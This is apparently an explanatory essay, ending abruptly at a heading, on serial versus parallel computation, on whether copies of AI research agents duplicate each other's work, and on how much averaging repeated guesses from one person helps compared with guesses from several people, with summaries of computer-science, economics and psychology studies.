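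The belief that P-complete problems can't be solved quickly in parallel is well supported, but such beliefs can turn out to be false. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis, although Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, had long doubted it. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that the new method takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time, whereas the hypothesis implied that the exponent must grow in proportion to n. The result doesn't settle whether P-complete problems have fast parallel methods.

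Proofs that a problem must be slow are also very hard to find. In November 2026, another OpenAI model proved that the number of gates a circuit needs to check whether all the items on a list are different grows faster than the length of the list. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) explains that, until then, the known lower limits for problems of this type grew only in proportion to the list. The new limit is on the number of gates, which corresponds to total work, but a proof that P-complete problems are inherently serial would have to put a lower limit on depth.

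### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to AI. They propose that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more steps in sequence, and that more parallel computation isn't enough. Their examples include reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems will change. They presented the work at a major machine-learning conference in 2026.

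They use Sudoku as an example. In an easy puzzle, a player can fill in many of the blanks independently, but in a hard one, each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra players speed up only the easy ones.

A language model with 96 layers does 96 steps in sequence each time it produces a token. If it writes out its reasoning and each new token depends on the earlier ones, 32,768 tokens give it about 3.1 million steps in sequence. A second copy that writes its own answer at the same time doubles the total work but not the number of steps in sequence.

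Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about diffusion models, which produce an image or a text by starting from random noise and removing it over many rounds. If each round uses a network with a fixed number of layers, the whole process can solve only problems that a fixed number of steps in sequence could solve, however many rounds there are. The theorem assumes that the model is well trained and that the complexity of the answer doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Thinking for longer may therefore add very little serial depth, even when it involves a long series of steps.

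Their other theorem, about decisions, uses an artificial game in which the opening move is a choice between two logic circuits. A player who always chose nearly as well as possible could also estimate how deep into any given circuit a value of 1 reaches. Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis showed in 1988 that even estimating this depth roughly is P-complete. So if P-complete problems have no fast parallel method, any fast parallel decision rule will do arbitrarily badly in some of these games.

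Liu and colleagues conjecture more broadly that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 110, a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, yet the automaton can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row. Colliding billiard balls can do the same if they are set up correctly. The case for cellular automata and interacting bodies is therefore strong, provided that P-complete problems cannot be solved quickly in parallel.

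The argument is weaker for mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues point out that a school word problem resembles a circuit, since the solver works out some quantities from others. But this resemblance only means that solving the problem is no harder than evaluating a circuit. To show that it is just as hard, they would have to turn any circuit into a word problem. That is easy if the word problems can be arbitrarily long and contrived, but few people ask questions like that. Liu and colleagues also note that their theory is about the hardest cases, and that a parallel method may solve most practical cases or give a close enough answer.

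Two workers can finish an "inherently serial" problem in almost half the time one would take. Predicting one cell of Rule 110 after 1,000 steps takes a million updates, but all the updates within a step can happen at once, so the serial depth is only 1,000. Two workers who split every row between them need just over 500,000 rounds, compared with a million for one worker. The theory only rules out using a vast number of processors to cut the 1,000 steps to a few dozen or a few hundred.

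A proof that every problem in P has a fast parallel method would undo the theory behind the hypothesis. In practice, evidence from real tasks would matter more. Liu and colleagues call for tests that vary the mix of serial and parallel computation. If wide, shallow systems matched deep ones on demanding tasks with the same total computation, that would count against the hypothesis.

Some of the evidence favours depth. On a task of controlling a humanoid body, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096, and longer chains of thought have beaten majority votes on some mathematics tests. Liu and colleagues also cite the board game Hex, in which programs played better when they searched more positions before each move. This result is less informative because a larger search increases total work as well as depth.

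### Adding people to a late project

Amdahl's law assumes that dividing the work takes no extra time. Processors that share a climate model have to exchange data wherever their pieces of the grid meet, and Surfing Complexity notes that supercomputers have special networks to speed this up. People have to exchange much more than numbers at a boundary. Brooks's law, from *The Mythical Man-Month*, holds that adding people to a late project makes it later. The new people need training, coordination takes more time, and someone has to divide the work again.

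Whether an extra person speeds up a project depends on how much work is left. Suppose a team of four takes on a fifth person, and one member spends four weeks training the newcomer full-time. If the team had six weeks of work left, the project now takes 6.4 weeks. If it had eight weeks left, the finish date doesn't change, and if it had 20, the project takes 17.6. In every case the project uses eight more person-weeks than it would have without the newcomer. A copy of a mind already doing the work would need no training, but from then on the two would have to tell each other what they had done.

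Communication sets a different limit, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Suppose a job contains 100 hours of perfectly divisible work, and each pair of people has to talk for an hour. A team of n then takes 100/n + (n − 1) hours.

| People | Pairs | Hours to finish | Total mind-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 51 | 102 |
| 10 | 45 | 19 | 190 |
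| 20 | 190 | 24 | 480 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 | 10,000 |

Ten people are the fastest team, and a hundred take as long as one. If the job is four times as large, the fastest team has 20 people and takes 39 hours, about twice as long as before. Liang finds similarly that when teams work with AI agents, the finishing time can grow with only the square root of the task's size, while the total human effort grows in proportion to it. For two people, the time spent talking is trivial. It would matter if they needed 50 hours to explain their thinking to each other, since each would then spend 100 hours on the job and finish no sooner than one person alone.

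A team can split a program into modules and agree in advance how they will fit together, so that most people need to talk to only a few others. Brooks called his own law an oversimplification. In the 1995 edition of his book, he discussed a computer simulation of software projects by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, in which adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it finish later.

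## Do copies with the same goal repeat each other's work?

A copy of a mind already working on a problem needs no training, but it may add nothing because it repeats the original's work.

Two copies with the same goal and the same knowledge tend to agree on which approach is most promising, both try it, and get the same result, which wastes the second copy's time. Each of these steps has exceptions, which suggest how a team of copies could avoid the waste.

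### From the same goal to the same result

The shared goal contributes least to repeated work, as the lock example showed. Shared knowledge and judgement contribute more, because they lead both copies to rank the possible approaches in the same order.

But copies have the same knowledge only at the start. If one spends the morning on algebra and the other on geometry, they will probably have different ideas by the afternoon. Duplication should therefore be worst at the beginning. It may return whenever the copies tell each other everything they have learned, since they then have the same knowledge again.

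Copies that rank the possible approaches the same way are certain to choose the same one only if each always takes its top-ranked approach. Language models choose each token partly at random, so two copies given the same problem may start differently. This helps less the more strongly the copies favour one approach. If a copy picks approach i with probability pᵢ, two copies pick the same one with probability Σpᵢ², and n copies try Σ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ] different approaches on average.

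Suppose there are eleven approaches, and each copy picks the favourite 80% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. Two copies then make the same choice 64% of the time, and six copies try only about two approaches in total. If all eleven were equally likely, two copies would make the same choice 9% of the time, and six would try nearly five approaches.

Even copies that choose the same approach may have different luck with it, as the parallel runs on the Costas array puzzle did. If both copies get the same result, the second can serve as a check, although their agreement means little if they made the same mistake.

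### What a shared dead end costs

In the earlier dead-end problem, half of all paths lead nowhere and the rest have a hazard rate of 1/5 a week. Two minds that choose their paths independently and work for ten weeks each have a 68% chance of success.

If two copies always choose the same path, both are stuck half the time. Otherwise, they work a combined 20 mind-weeks on a good path and fail with probability e^(−4), or about 2%. Their chance of success is therefore 0.5 × (1 − e^(−4)), or about 49%, the same as for one mind that stays on a single path for 20 weeks. The copies finish in half the calendar time, but they are no better protected against choosing a bad path.

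If the copies also had the same luck at every step, the second would add nothing, and the chance of success would fall to 43%. But copies can also do better than independent minds. Suppose there are two paths and exactly one is a dead end. If each copy takes a different path, one is certain to be on the good path, and the chance of success is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%.

| Two copies, ten weeks each | Chance of success |
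|---|---|
| Same path, same luck | 43% |
| Same path, independent luck | 49% |
| Paths chosen independently | 68% |
| One copy on each of two paths, exactly one of them good | 86% |

The copies are equally able in all four rows. A single mind could also reach 86% in 20 weeks by switching to the other path after ten, so splitting up only saves calendar time.

### How identical minds can split up

If two identical copies in identical rooms must each choose the left or right path, and neither has a coin to flip, they will reason the same way and choose the same path. Thinking "the other will go left, so I'll go right" doesn't help, because the other copy is thinking the same thing. To choose differently, they need something that differs between them.

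A random draw is enough to assign copies to different paths. Two copies can each flip a coin, and flip again if the results match. This takes two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still tied after ten is less than one in a thousand. In a larger group, each copy can draw a number between one and a million, and the copy with the lowest number takes the first path. With 100 copies, the chance that any two draw the same number is about 0.5%.

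An even simpler method is to number the copies in advance. A copy that knows it is number three of five can list the five best approaches and take the third. Because the copies have the same judgement, they will write much the same list without communicating, while five different people would have to negotiate one. If the copies' lists differ by chance, one copy can write the list for all of them.

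*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of AI research agents, all running on the same language model, that splits up in a similar way. The agents start with no teams, propose research directions on a shared forum, and vote on when to stop talking. The analyst whose name comes last alphabetically then writes down who will work on what, a rule meant to ensure that exactly one agent does the job, regardless of ability.

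The agents also need to avoid claiming the same experiment. To claim one, an agent has to update the latest version of the queue. If another agent has changed the queue in the meantime, the system rejects the update and the agent has to read the queue again.

### Ten scientists and two methods

The philosopher Philip Kitcher raised the same problem for science as a whole in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Even when scientists all agree, with good reason, that one method is the most likely to work, the community can do better if some of them work on another.

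Suppose ten scientists have a year to solve a problem, and exactly one of two methods can work. On the evidence, method A has a 60% chance of being the right one and method B has a 40% chance. Each scientist on the right method has an independent 20% chance of solving the problem within the year. If n scientists work on A, the chance that somebody succeeds is

0.6 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁿ).

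If all ten back A, the chance is 54%. If six work on A and four on B, it is 68%, the highest possible. The tenth scientist on A adds only 1.6 percentage points, while the first on B adds eight.

Kitcher argued that ambition can spread scientists across methods when a pure concern for the truth would not. Suppose whoever solves the problem first wins a prize, and everyone on the right method is equally likely to be first. With all ten on A, each scientist has a 5.4% chance of the prize, and one who moves to B has an 8% chance. Scientists keep moving until seven are on A and three on B, when nobody would gain by switching. The chance that somebody solves the problem is then 67%, almost as high as under the best plan.

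Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), which examines why the first discoverer gets nearly all the credit. Suppose two methods can each succeed, independently, with chances of 80% and 50%, and the stronger one is always faster. If every success earned a prize, a team using the weaker method would win one half the time. But its success benefits society only when the stronger method fails, so adding the weaker method raises the overall chance of success from 80% to 90%. Under the priority rule, only the first discoverer wins, so the weaker method earns the prize 10% of the time, which matches its contribution. Strevens concluded that the priority rule sends more scientists to the stronger method than a prize for every success would, and that this is better for society.

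Scientists who share one goal will spread across methods without a prize if each works where they would add the most, rather than on the method most likely to be right. But copies that make this choice at the same moment may all switch together. If all ten are working on method A, each sees that method B is neglected and moves to it, which leaves them worse off than before.

Choosing at random solves this even if the copies can't communicate. If each copy privately chooses A with probability 60%, the chance of success is 66%.

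| Arrangement | On method A | On method B | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone backs the likelier method | 10 | 0 | 54% |
| Everyone moves to the neglected method | 0 | 10 | 36% |
| Everyone races for a prize | 7 | 3 | 67% |
| Everyone draws lots privately | About 6 | About 4 | 66% |
| Best plan | 6 | 4 | 68% |

### Rivals and teammates

The race for a prize leaves one scientist too many on A. Similarly, Dasgupta and Maskin model two rival research teams that each pick a project from a line running from 0 to 1, and prove that, under their assumptions, the teams choose projects that are too alike. When one team moves away from the other, the second team becomes more likely to succeed if the first fails. Society benefits from that, but the team that moved does not, so it doesn't move far enough.

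In one version of their model, a project can only succeed or fail. A project in the middle of the line has, say, a 40% chance of success, and the chance falls with the square of the distance from the middle, to 30% at either end. Projects at the same point always succeed or fail together, while projects at opposite ends are independent. If both teams choose the middle, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. Placing the projects about 0.85 of the line's length apart raises that chance to 52%, the highest possible. Rivals who split the prize when both succeed choose projects only about 0.38 apart, which gives a 48% chance.

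Dasgupta and Maskin point out that simultaneous discoveries don't prove that researchers duplicate too much, because even the best plan would produce some. But they tentatively conclude that there are more of them than that plan would produce.

Copies with the same goal would count each other's success as their own, so each would be willing to try a different approach from the other. They also have no reason to hide their results from each other. By contrast, Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026) observe in *MACC* that scientists who compete to be first with a discovery have a motive to withhold findings, so several groups end up testing the same hypothesis. They propose a shared record that rewards AI agents run by different organisations for sharing results and for reproducing each other's. They report no experiments on the proposal, but copies that work for one owner shouldn't need the rewards.

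A shared goal therefore reduces duplication only among minds that can coordinate. Copies that can't coordinate duplicate work because each sees the same best option and doesn't know what the others are about to do. In the example with ten scientists, a copy that knew the other nine were on A would go to B because it shared their goal.

### Six agents working alone

Gao and colleagues tested what happens when AI research agents lose contact with each other. The agents tried to improve a program that trains a small language model. In each experiment, an agent changed the program, trained the model for five minutes and measured how well it predicted new text. The original program scored 0.998 bits per byte, where lower is better.

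In one version of the test, six agents worked without seeing what the others did. For five of them, the first improvement was to halve the amount of text processed in each training step, and each found it within two experiments. Roughly a third of the group's 50 experiments were duplicates.

| Arrangement, 50 experiments in total | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Six isolated agents | 0.9833 |
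| One agent working in sequence | 0.9790 |
| Coordinated team of nine agents | 0.9777 |

The six isolated agents achieved 77% of the improvement that one agent made with the same number of experiments. Gao and colleagues ran each arrangement only once at this length, but the gap of 0.0043 is unlikely to be luck because random variation between runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0007.

The coordinated team's lead over the single agent is much less certain. It is only 0.0013, and two more runs of the same team ended at 0.9795 and 0.9780, one on each side of the single agent's score. Both sides had the same number of experiments but not the same number of mind-hours. The team used more tokens because its agents spent time on discussion.

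Duplication only partly explains why the isolated agents did badly. Each ran about eight experiments, so none could build a long series of improvements. Those that got beyond the first few steps went in different directions, as one would expect of copies with different experiences. They ended up with incompatible programs and no way to combine their successes.

Gao and colleagues also compared isolated agents with full teams on three biomedical prediction tasks. In a third arrangement, agents could share their results and the best program so far but could not comment on each other's work.

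| Task (higher is better) | Isolated agents | Shared results, no discussion | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drugs block a channel in the heart | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.867 |
| Which cells communicate | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| How strongly drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.784 | 0.714 | 0.873 |

The full team did best on all three tasks, but most of these scores come from single runs. On the heart-channel task, three runs of the full team averaged 0.853, the same as the isolated agents' score. Isolation clearly lowered the score only on the cell task. On the other two tasks, agents that shared results without discussing them did worse than agents that shared nothing.

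On the language-model task, agents that shared results without discussion scored 0.9814, better than isolated agents but worse than the full team. They needed about 1.85 times as many experiments as a comparable full team to reach a similar score. Gao and colleagues attribute this to groups searching the same ranges of settings, which comments would have prevented.

A single mind can repeat itself too. In another test, a single agent and a team both started from the team's best program, with the same list of directions that had already failed. The team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values and never proposed the change that gave the team its first success.

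Adding agents did not reliably help, even when they coordinated. On the language-model task, teams of two, four and nine all scored 0.9777 or 0.9778, while a team of 14 did worse, at 0.9821. On a protein task where higher is better, two agents scored 0.874 and 14 scored 0.506. Gao and colleagues list duplicate proposals among the signs that a team has grown too large.

### Shared notes and assigned tasks

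CORAL is a system in which several AI agents choose their own experiments and share their attempts and notes. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) traced how two of its agents still duplicated each other's work while rewriting libexpat, a library that reads XML files, in a low-level programming language.

One agent raised the score to 8.42, and the other adopted its program as a starting point. Both then added a check for duplicate attribute names. They submitted their versions two minutes apart, and both versions scored 8.74. The code was nearly identical, down to the name of a helper function. The second agent had read the shared log at the start of its session, before the first agent had submitted anything, and had not looked again.

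Both agents noticed the overlap. The second then posted a note to reserve the next feature, but the first had last checked the notes before that one appeared, and it built the same feature. Both versions scored 9.79. Within 13 minutes, both agents had built the same two features. CORAL recorded the repeats as improvements because it compared each new program with its own predecessor, not with the team's best.

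Sharing the program may have made this duplication more likely, because both agents started from the same point and neither knew what the other would do next. In another CORAL run, an agent read an old note in the shared record about a feature missing from the best current program. Restoring the feature raised the score from 88.46 to 89.01. Two other agents then restored the same feature and gained nothing.

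Zhang and colleagues designed a system that assigns tasks instead. An advisor, which runs on the same language model as the workers, reads a summary of what the team has tried and gives each worker a separate experiment. To test whether the assignments helped, they continued some runs from a saved point without giving them to the workers. In one run, the advisor had proposed three different tasks, but all three workers independently chose to decode the same kind of XML text, and none improved the score. In each of the other two runs from that point, all three workers also chose the same feature as each other.

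| Task and starting point | Average progress with assignments | Average progress without |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small program, early | 25.7 processor cycles saved | 23.0 |
| Speeding up a small program, later | 27.0 processor cycles saved | 14.7 |
| Rewriting libexpat, early | 2.66 points gained | 0.42 |
| Rewriting libexpat, later | 2.44 points gained | 1.16 |

Each figure is an average of three runs. Duplication doesn't explain all of the difference, because the advisor also knew more than any worker and could suggest better experiments. Zhang and colleagues note that their examples don't measure how often workers repeat each other. The workers couldn't see each other's programs, so the test compares giving workers assignments with leaving them isolated, not with letting them share notes.

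Average progress fell on both tasks when Zhang and colleagues kept the assignments but let every worker read the full record and the other workers' programs. The advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens.

When workers were assigned tasks, dividing the same number of tokens among more of them barely changed the result on the program-speeding task. Teams of one, three, seven and 15 workers all finished between 1,107 and 1,113 cycles, and the largest team took 15 hours instead of 98. Results on four software tasks were less consistent. Three workers scored 45.2 on one of them, compared with 14.8 for one worker, but a single worker did best on another. Most of these figures come from single runs.

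### The same program and the same metaphor

A shared record seems to be most useful for preventing repeated mistakes. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) studied agents that explore a tree of programs for prediction tasks. When a program crashed, only the next program on that branch received the error message. In one system, 46% of programs hit a bug that had already appeared elsewhere in the same run. A shared list of known bugs and fixes, along with rules for abandoning hopeless branches, reduced this to 7.8%. The number of runs that would have earned a gold medal in the original human competitions rose from 22 to 38 out of 90.

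A list of bugs doesn't supply new ideas, however. Au and colleagues say that language models often write nearly the same program again and again, so a search can have many branches but very little variety. They didn't measure how often this happens, but they suspect it explains why a better method of choosing between branches made results more consistent without improving the best ones much.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers were on open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, rather than on research. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 requests from each of 25 models and scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For answers from different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so replacing a copy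 with another model may add less variety than one would expect.

These scores exaggerate how often the models had the same idea. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models did repeat some ideas. Neither study collected human answers, so we don't know whether people's answers would have been more varied.

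Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the ideas themselves. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85% did, so two of these answers picked at random would both use the river 72% of the time. But time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tested.

More randomness did little to help. Jiang and colleagues tried a method of choosing tokens meant to produce more varied text, but 61% of the similarity scores were still above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the method doesn't add much variety, and they found that changing the prompt does. The models could already produce the rarer metaphors, but 26 of the 37 that appeared came up only in answers that offered several at once. One copy can therefore list many ideas for the others to divide, whereas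 copies each asked for one idea will mostly give the same common one.

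## Is a second mind worth more than a second thought?

If two copies both compare time to a river, the second adds nothing to the first. Two estimates of a number are rarely identical, though, and averaging them tends to help even when both come from the same person. Someone estimating a quantity can therefore make a second guess instead of asking somebody else, and psychologists have measured how much each one helps.

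### Three kinds of error

Suppose a jar holds 1,000 beans. Most people guess too low because they can't see the beans in the middle, and the average guess of a very large crowd is 900. Anna tends to guess lower than most. If she could guess many times, forgetting each answer before giving the next, her guesses would average 840, but today she guesses 810.

Anna's guess is 190 beans short, and the error has three parts. The 100 beans that everyone misses are a shared bias. The 60 beans between the crowd's average and her own average are her personal bias. The last 30 are noise, which would be different if she guessed tomorrow.

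Asking Anna many times and averaging her answers removes only the noise, so the result approaches 840. Averaging one answer each from many people also removes their personal biases, because some people guess above the crowd's average and others below it. That result approaches 900. Neither method reaches 1,000, because averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares.

To compare the two methods, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, write the error in person i's jth guess as

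xᵢⱼ = μ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ,

where μ is the shared bias, uᵢ is the personal bias and vᵢⱼ is the noise. Personal biases average out to zero across people, and their variance, or average square, is τ². Noise also averages out to zero, and its variance is σ².

Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n. If T people guess once each, this shrinks both the personal biases and the noise, and the expected squared error of their average is

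μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T.

If one person guesses t times, the personal bias is the same every time, so only the noise shrinks. The expected squared error is then

μ² + τ² + σ²/t.

As one person makes more guesses, σ²/t falls towards zero and the error approaches μ² + τ². A group of T people has the same error when (τ² + σ²)/T = τ², so endless guesses from one person are worth T = 1 + σ²/τ² people.

Take σ² = 1 and τ² = 2, and leave the shared bias aside, since it is the same in every case.

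| Guesses | Error from personal bias | Error from noise | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Two guesses by one person | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| One guess each by two people | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Endless guesses by one person | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With these numbers, endless guesses from one person are worth as much as one guess each from 1.5 people, so two people who guess once each do better than one person who keeps guessing forever.

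A second guess lowers the squared error by σ²/2, while a second person lowers it by (σ² + τ²)/2. With the same number of guesses, two equally skilled people therefore do at least as well on average as one, and they tie only if nobody has a personal bias. One person can beat two people who guess once each by guessing more often, but only if the noise (σ²) is larger than the personal bias (τ²). If σ² were 2 and τ² were 1, ten guesses by one person would leave an error of 1.2, compared with 1.5 for two people.

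In a 1930s experiment, averaging repeated rankings from one person improved the result about as much as averaging rankings from different people. Herzog and Hertwig, in *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*, describe how the psychologist J. R. Stroop had people rank identical-looking weights from lightest to heaviest, some of them up to 50 times. They attribute this to people being unable to remember their earlier rankings because the weights looked the same. But forgetting only makes the random errors independent, so the participants must also have had very little personal bias.

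### The same question three weeks later

The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler revived the subject in 2008 with *Measuring the Crowd Within*. They asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then, without warning, asked them for a second, different guess. 255 people guessed again immediately and 173 did so three weeks later.

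In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and a second guess after three weeks about a third as much. Under the three-part split, endless guesses from one person would be worth about as much as one guess each from 1.1 people without a delay, or 1.5 people with one.

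Vul told Scientific American, in *Are Three Guesses Better Than One?*, that people draw each guess from a range of values they consider possible. For instance, someone might picture a map of the world's airports slightly differently each time. A delay between guesses could help because people forget their first answer and no longer stay close to it.

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with psychology students and registered their methods and main analyses in advance. The immediate group had 471 participants and the delayed group had 140.

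| Average squared error, in squared percentage points | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The replication found a benefit from averaging in both groups, but not the extra benefit from waiting. In the original experiment, averaging improved on the first guess by 47 points without a delay and by 95 with one. In the replication, the improvements were 48 and 50. When Steegen and colleagues compared the average with the second guess instead, a delay did increase the improvement. However, they hadn't planned this comparison, and it showed no clear effect in Vul and Pashler's data.

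Despite the extra thought, the second guesses were also less accurate than the first in all four groups. The participants hadn't looked up the answers in the meantime, and their second guesses were useful only because the errors differed somewhat from those in the first.

### 1.2 million guesses at a casino

Much larger samples come from a Dutch casino chain, which ran a guessing competition in the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors estimated how many objects were in a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass, and those with the closest guess shared €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem analysed all 1.2 million estimates. In each year, about 60,000 people guessed more than once.

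The guesses varied so widely that their ordinary average was between 346% and 911% too high, so van Dolder and van den Assem averaged the logarithms instead, which gives less weight to very large guesses. Even then, the 2015 average was 86% too high and no better than about half of the individual guesses, because averaging more than 400,000 guesses did not remove the bias they shared.

The researchers measured the value of repeated guesses by calculating how many different people's guesses would give the same accuracy. Because some players improved with practice, the researchers repeated the calculation with each player's guesses in random order to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of learning.

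| Guesses by one person | Worth in people | Worth without learning | Prediction if τ² is twice σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.44 to 1.66 | 1.34 to 1.41 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.63 to 1.96 | 1.43 to 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Unlimited | 1.59 to 2.06 | 1.46 to 1.57 | 1.50 |

The ranges cover different years and groups of players. Without learning, personal bias had about twice the variance of noise, as in the example where a single guess had an error of 3. In every sample, ten guesses by one person were worth less than one guess each by two people. Even an unlimited number of guesses by one person was worth, at best, barely more than one guess each by two people.

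Averaging repeated guesses helped more when players waited between them. When players entered two guesses at the same moment, the correlation between the guesses was above 0.8, and averaging them reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%. When several weeks passed between guesses, the correlation fell to about 0.5, and averaging guesses made more than five weeks apart reduced the squared error by about 30%.

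In the three-part split, the correlation between two guesses by the same person is τ²/(τ² + σ²), and the average of endless guesses by one person is worth single guesses from 1 divided by that correlation people. That is 1.25 people if the correlation is 0.8, and two if it is 0.5. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that endless guesses with very long gaps between them are worth 1.75 to 1.99 people. They found that the part of the correlation that fades with time halves about every eight days, so waiting overnight gains little of the benefit.

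This is better evidence for delay than the two smaller experiments, but it isn't conclusive. Players chose when to guess, and those who returned weeks later may have differed from those who entered several guesses at once. Players could also talk to each other between visits. Because only the closest guess could win, someone entering five guesses together had a reason to spread them out, which would make them look more independent than five honest attempts.

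All the players saw the same container, so their personal biases could come only from differences in eyesight, geometric skill and understanding of the task. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect personal bias to matter more in most other situations, where people also have different information, which would make a second person even more valuable compared with a second guess. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a much wider gap on a survey question about a distance. Averaging two guesses by the same person reduced the error by 2 to 13 kilometres, while averaging guesses by two people reduced it by about 200. This result comes from only one question, and its author warns that it may depend on how he analysed the data.

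### How two people should share two projects

In a university press release, *Averaging the wisdom of crowds* (2017), van Dolder concludes that if two people have two projects that need estimates, they should both work on both projects instead of taking one each.

Suppose σ² = 1, τ² = 2, and two people each have time for two guesses. If they take one project each and guess twice, the squared error is 2.5 on both projects. If they each guess once on both projects, it is 1.5. The total number of guesses and the calendar time are the same in both cases.

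The advice assumes that a guess takes no preparation. If each project takes four weeks to learn, as in the earlier example with a start-up time, sharing both projects adds eight person-weeks of learning. The pair may do better to take one project each and ask each other for a quick opinion at the end.

### Arguing against one's own answer

A person can also try to make a second guess less like the first without waiting. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students for the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. They then told half of the students to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons suggested that it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate on that basis. The others simply guessed again.

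If Anna always pictures the jar as narrower than it is, asking her to guess again won't help, but asking what she may have got wrong might, by changing the assumptions behind her answer. Part of her personal bias would then vary from one guess to the next and could average out like noise.

A second guess can help even when it is worse than the first. If the true date is 1700 and the first guess is 1710, averaging the two helps as long as the second guess is between 1670 and 1710. A second guess of 1680 is twice as far out as the first, but it brings the average to 1695.

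Simply guessing again reduced the error by 0.3%, arguing against the first answer reduced it by 4.1%, and averaging with another student's guess reduced it by 7.1%. Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a second opinion people produce by arguing against their own first answer is worth about half as much as someone else's opinion.

In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis reanalysed the data and found no advantage for the four instructions. Students who just guessed again had repeated their first answer on 20% of the questions, compared with less than 1% for those who argued against it. Herzog and Hertwig had measured the improvement on each question and taken each student's median, which the repeated answers pulled towards zero. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By that measure, both groups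 improved by 5.1 years, from a median error of about 131 years.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accepted in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, that the advantage depends on how one measures accuracy. They argued that reluctance to change an answer is a real part of how people think, so a measure shouldn't ignore it. That is reasonable, but the effect disappears under another sensible measure, so it is weak support for the claim that arguing with oneself is worth half a person.

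One of the four instructions may even do harm. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine experiments in which they asked 8,465 people for two guesses. Before the second guess, they asked some participants whether their first had been too high or too low. Most questions were about other participants, such as what percentage of them preferred cats to dogs.

Suppose someone's guesses vary around the correct answer of 55%, with a standard deviation of ten points, and the first guess is 62%. If they start afresh, the second guess will probably be lower, and the average of the two has a 64% chance of being closer to 55% than the first. But if they start from 62% and adjust it in a random direction, the chance is only 44%, because the second guess carries over the error in the first and averaging doesn't cancel it.

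The question about direction seems to push people towards the second method. In a laboratory experiment, the average was better than the first guess in 55% of cases without the question and 49% with it. Participants' first guesses were usually already too far from 50%, and the question made them more likely to move further away.

When the correct answer is extreme, moving away from the middle helps. On questions such as what percentage of people own a television (95%), averaging two guesses helped in 58% of cases when people were asked whether their first guess was too high or too low, up from 53% when they weren't. On questions with moderate answers in the same experiment, asking lowered the share from 51% to 48%. Someone who doesn't know whether the answer is extreme would do better to make a fresh guess than to correct the first one.

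In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023) asked people for their own estimate and then for the estimate they thought the public would give. The average of the two was more accurate than the first estimate.

### What a copy adds to an estimate

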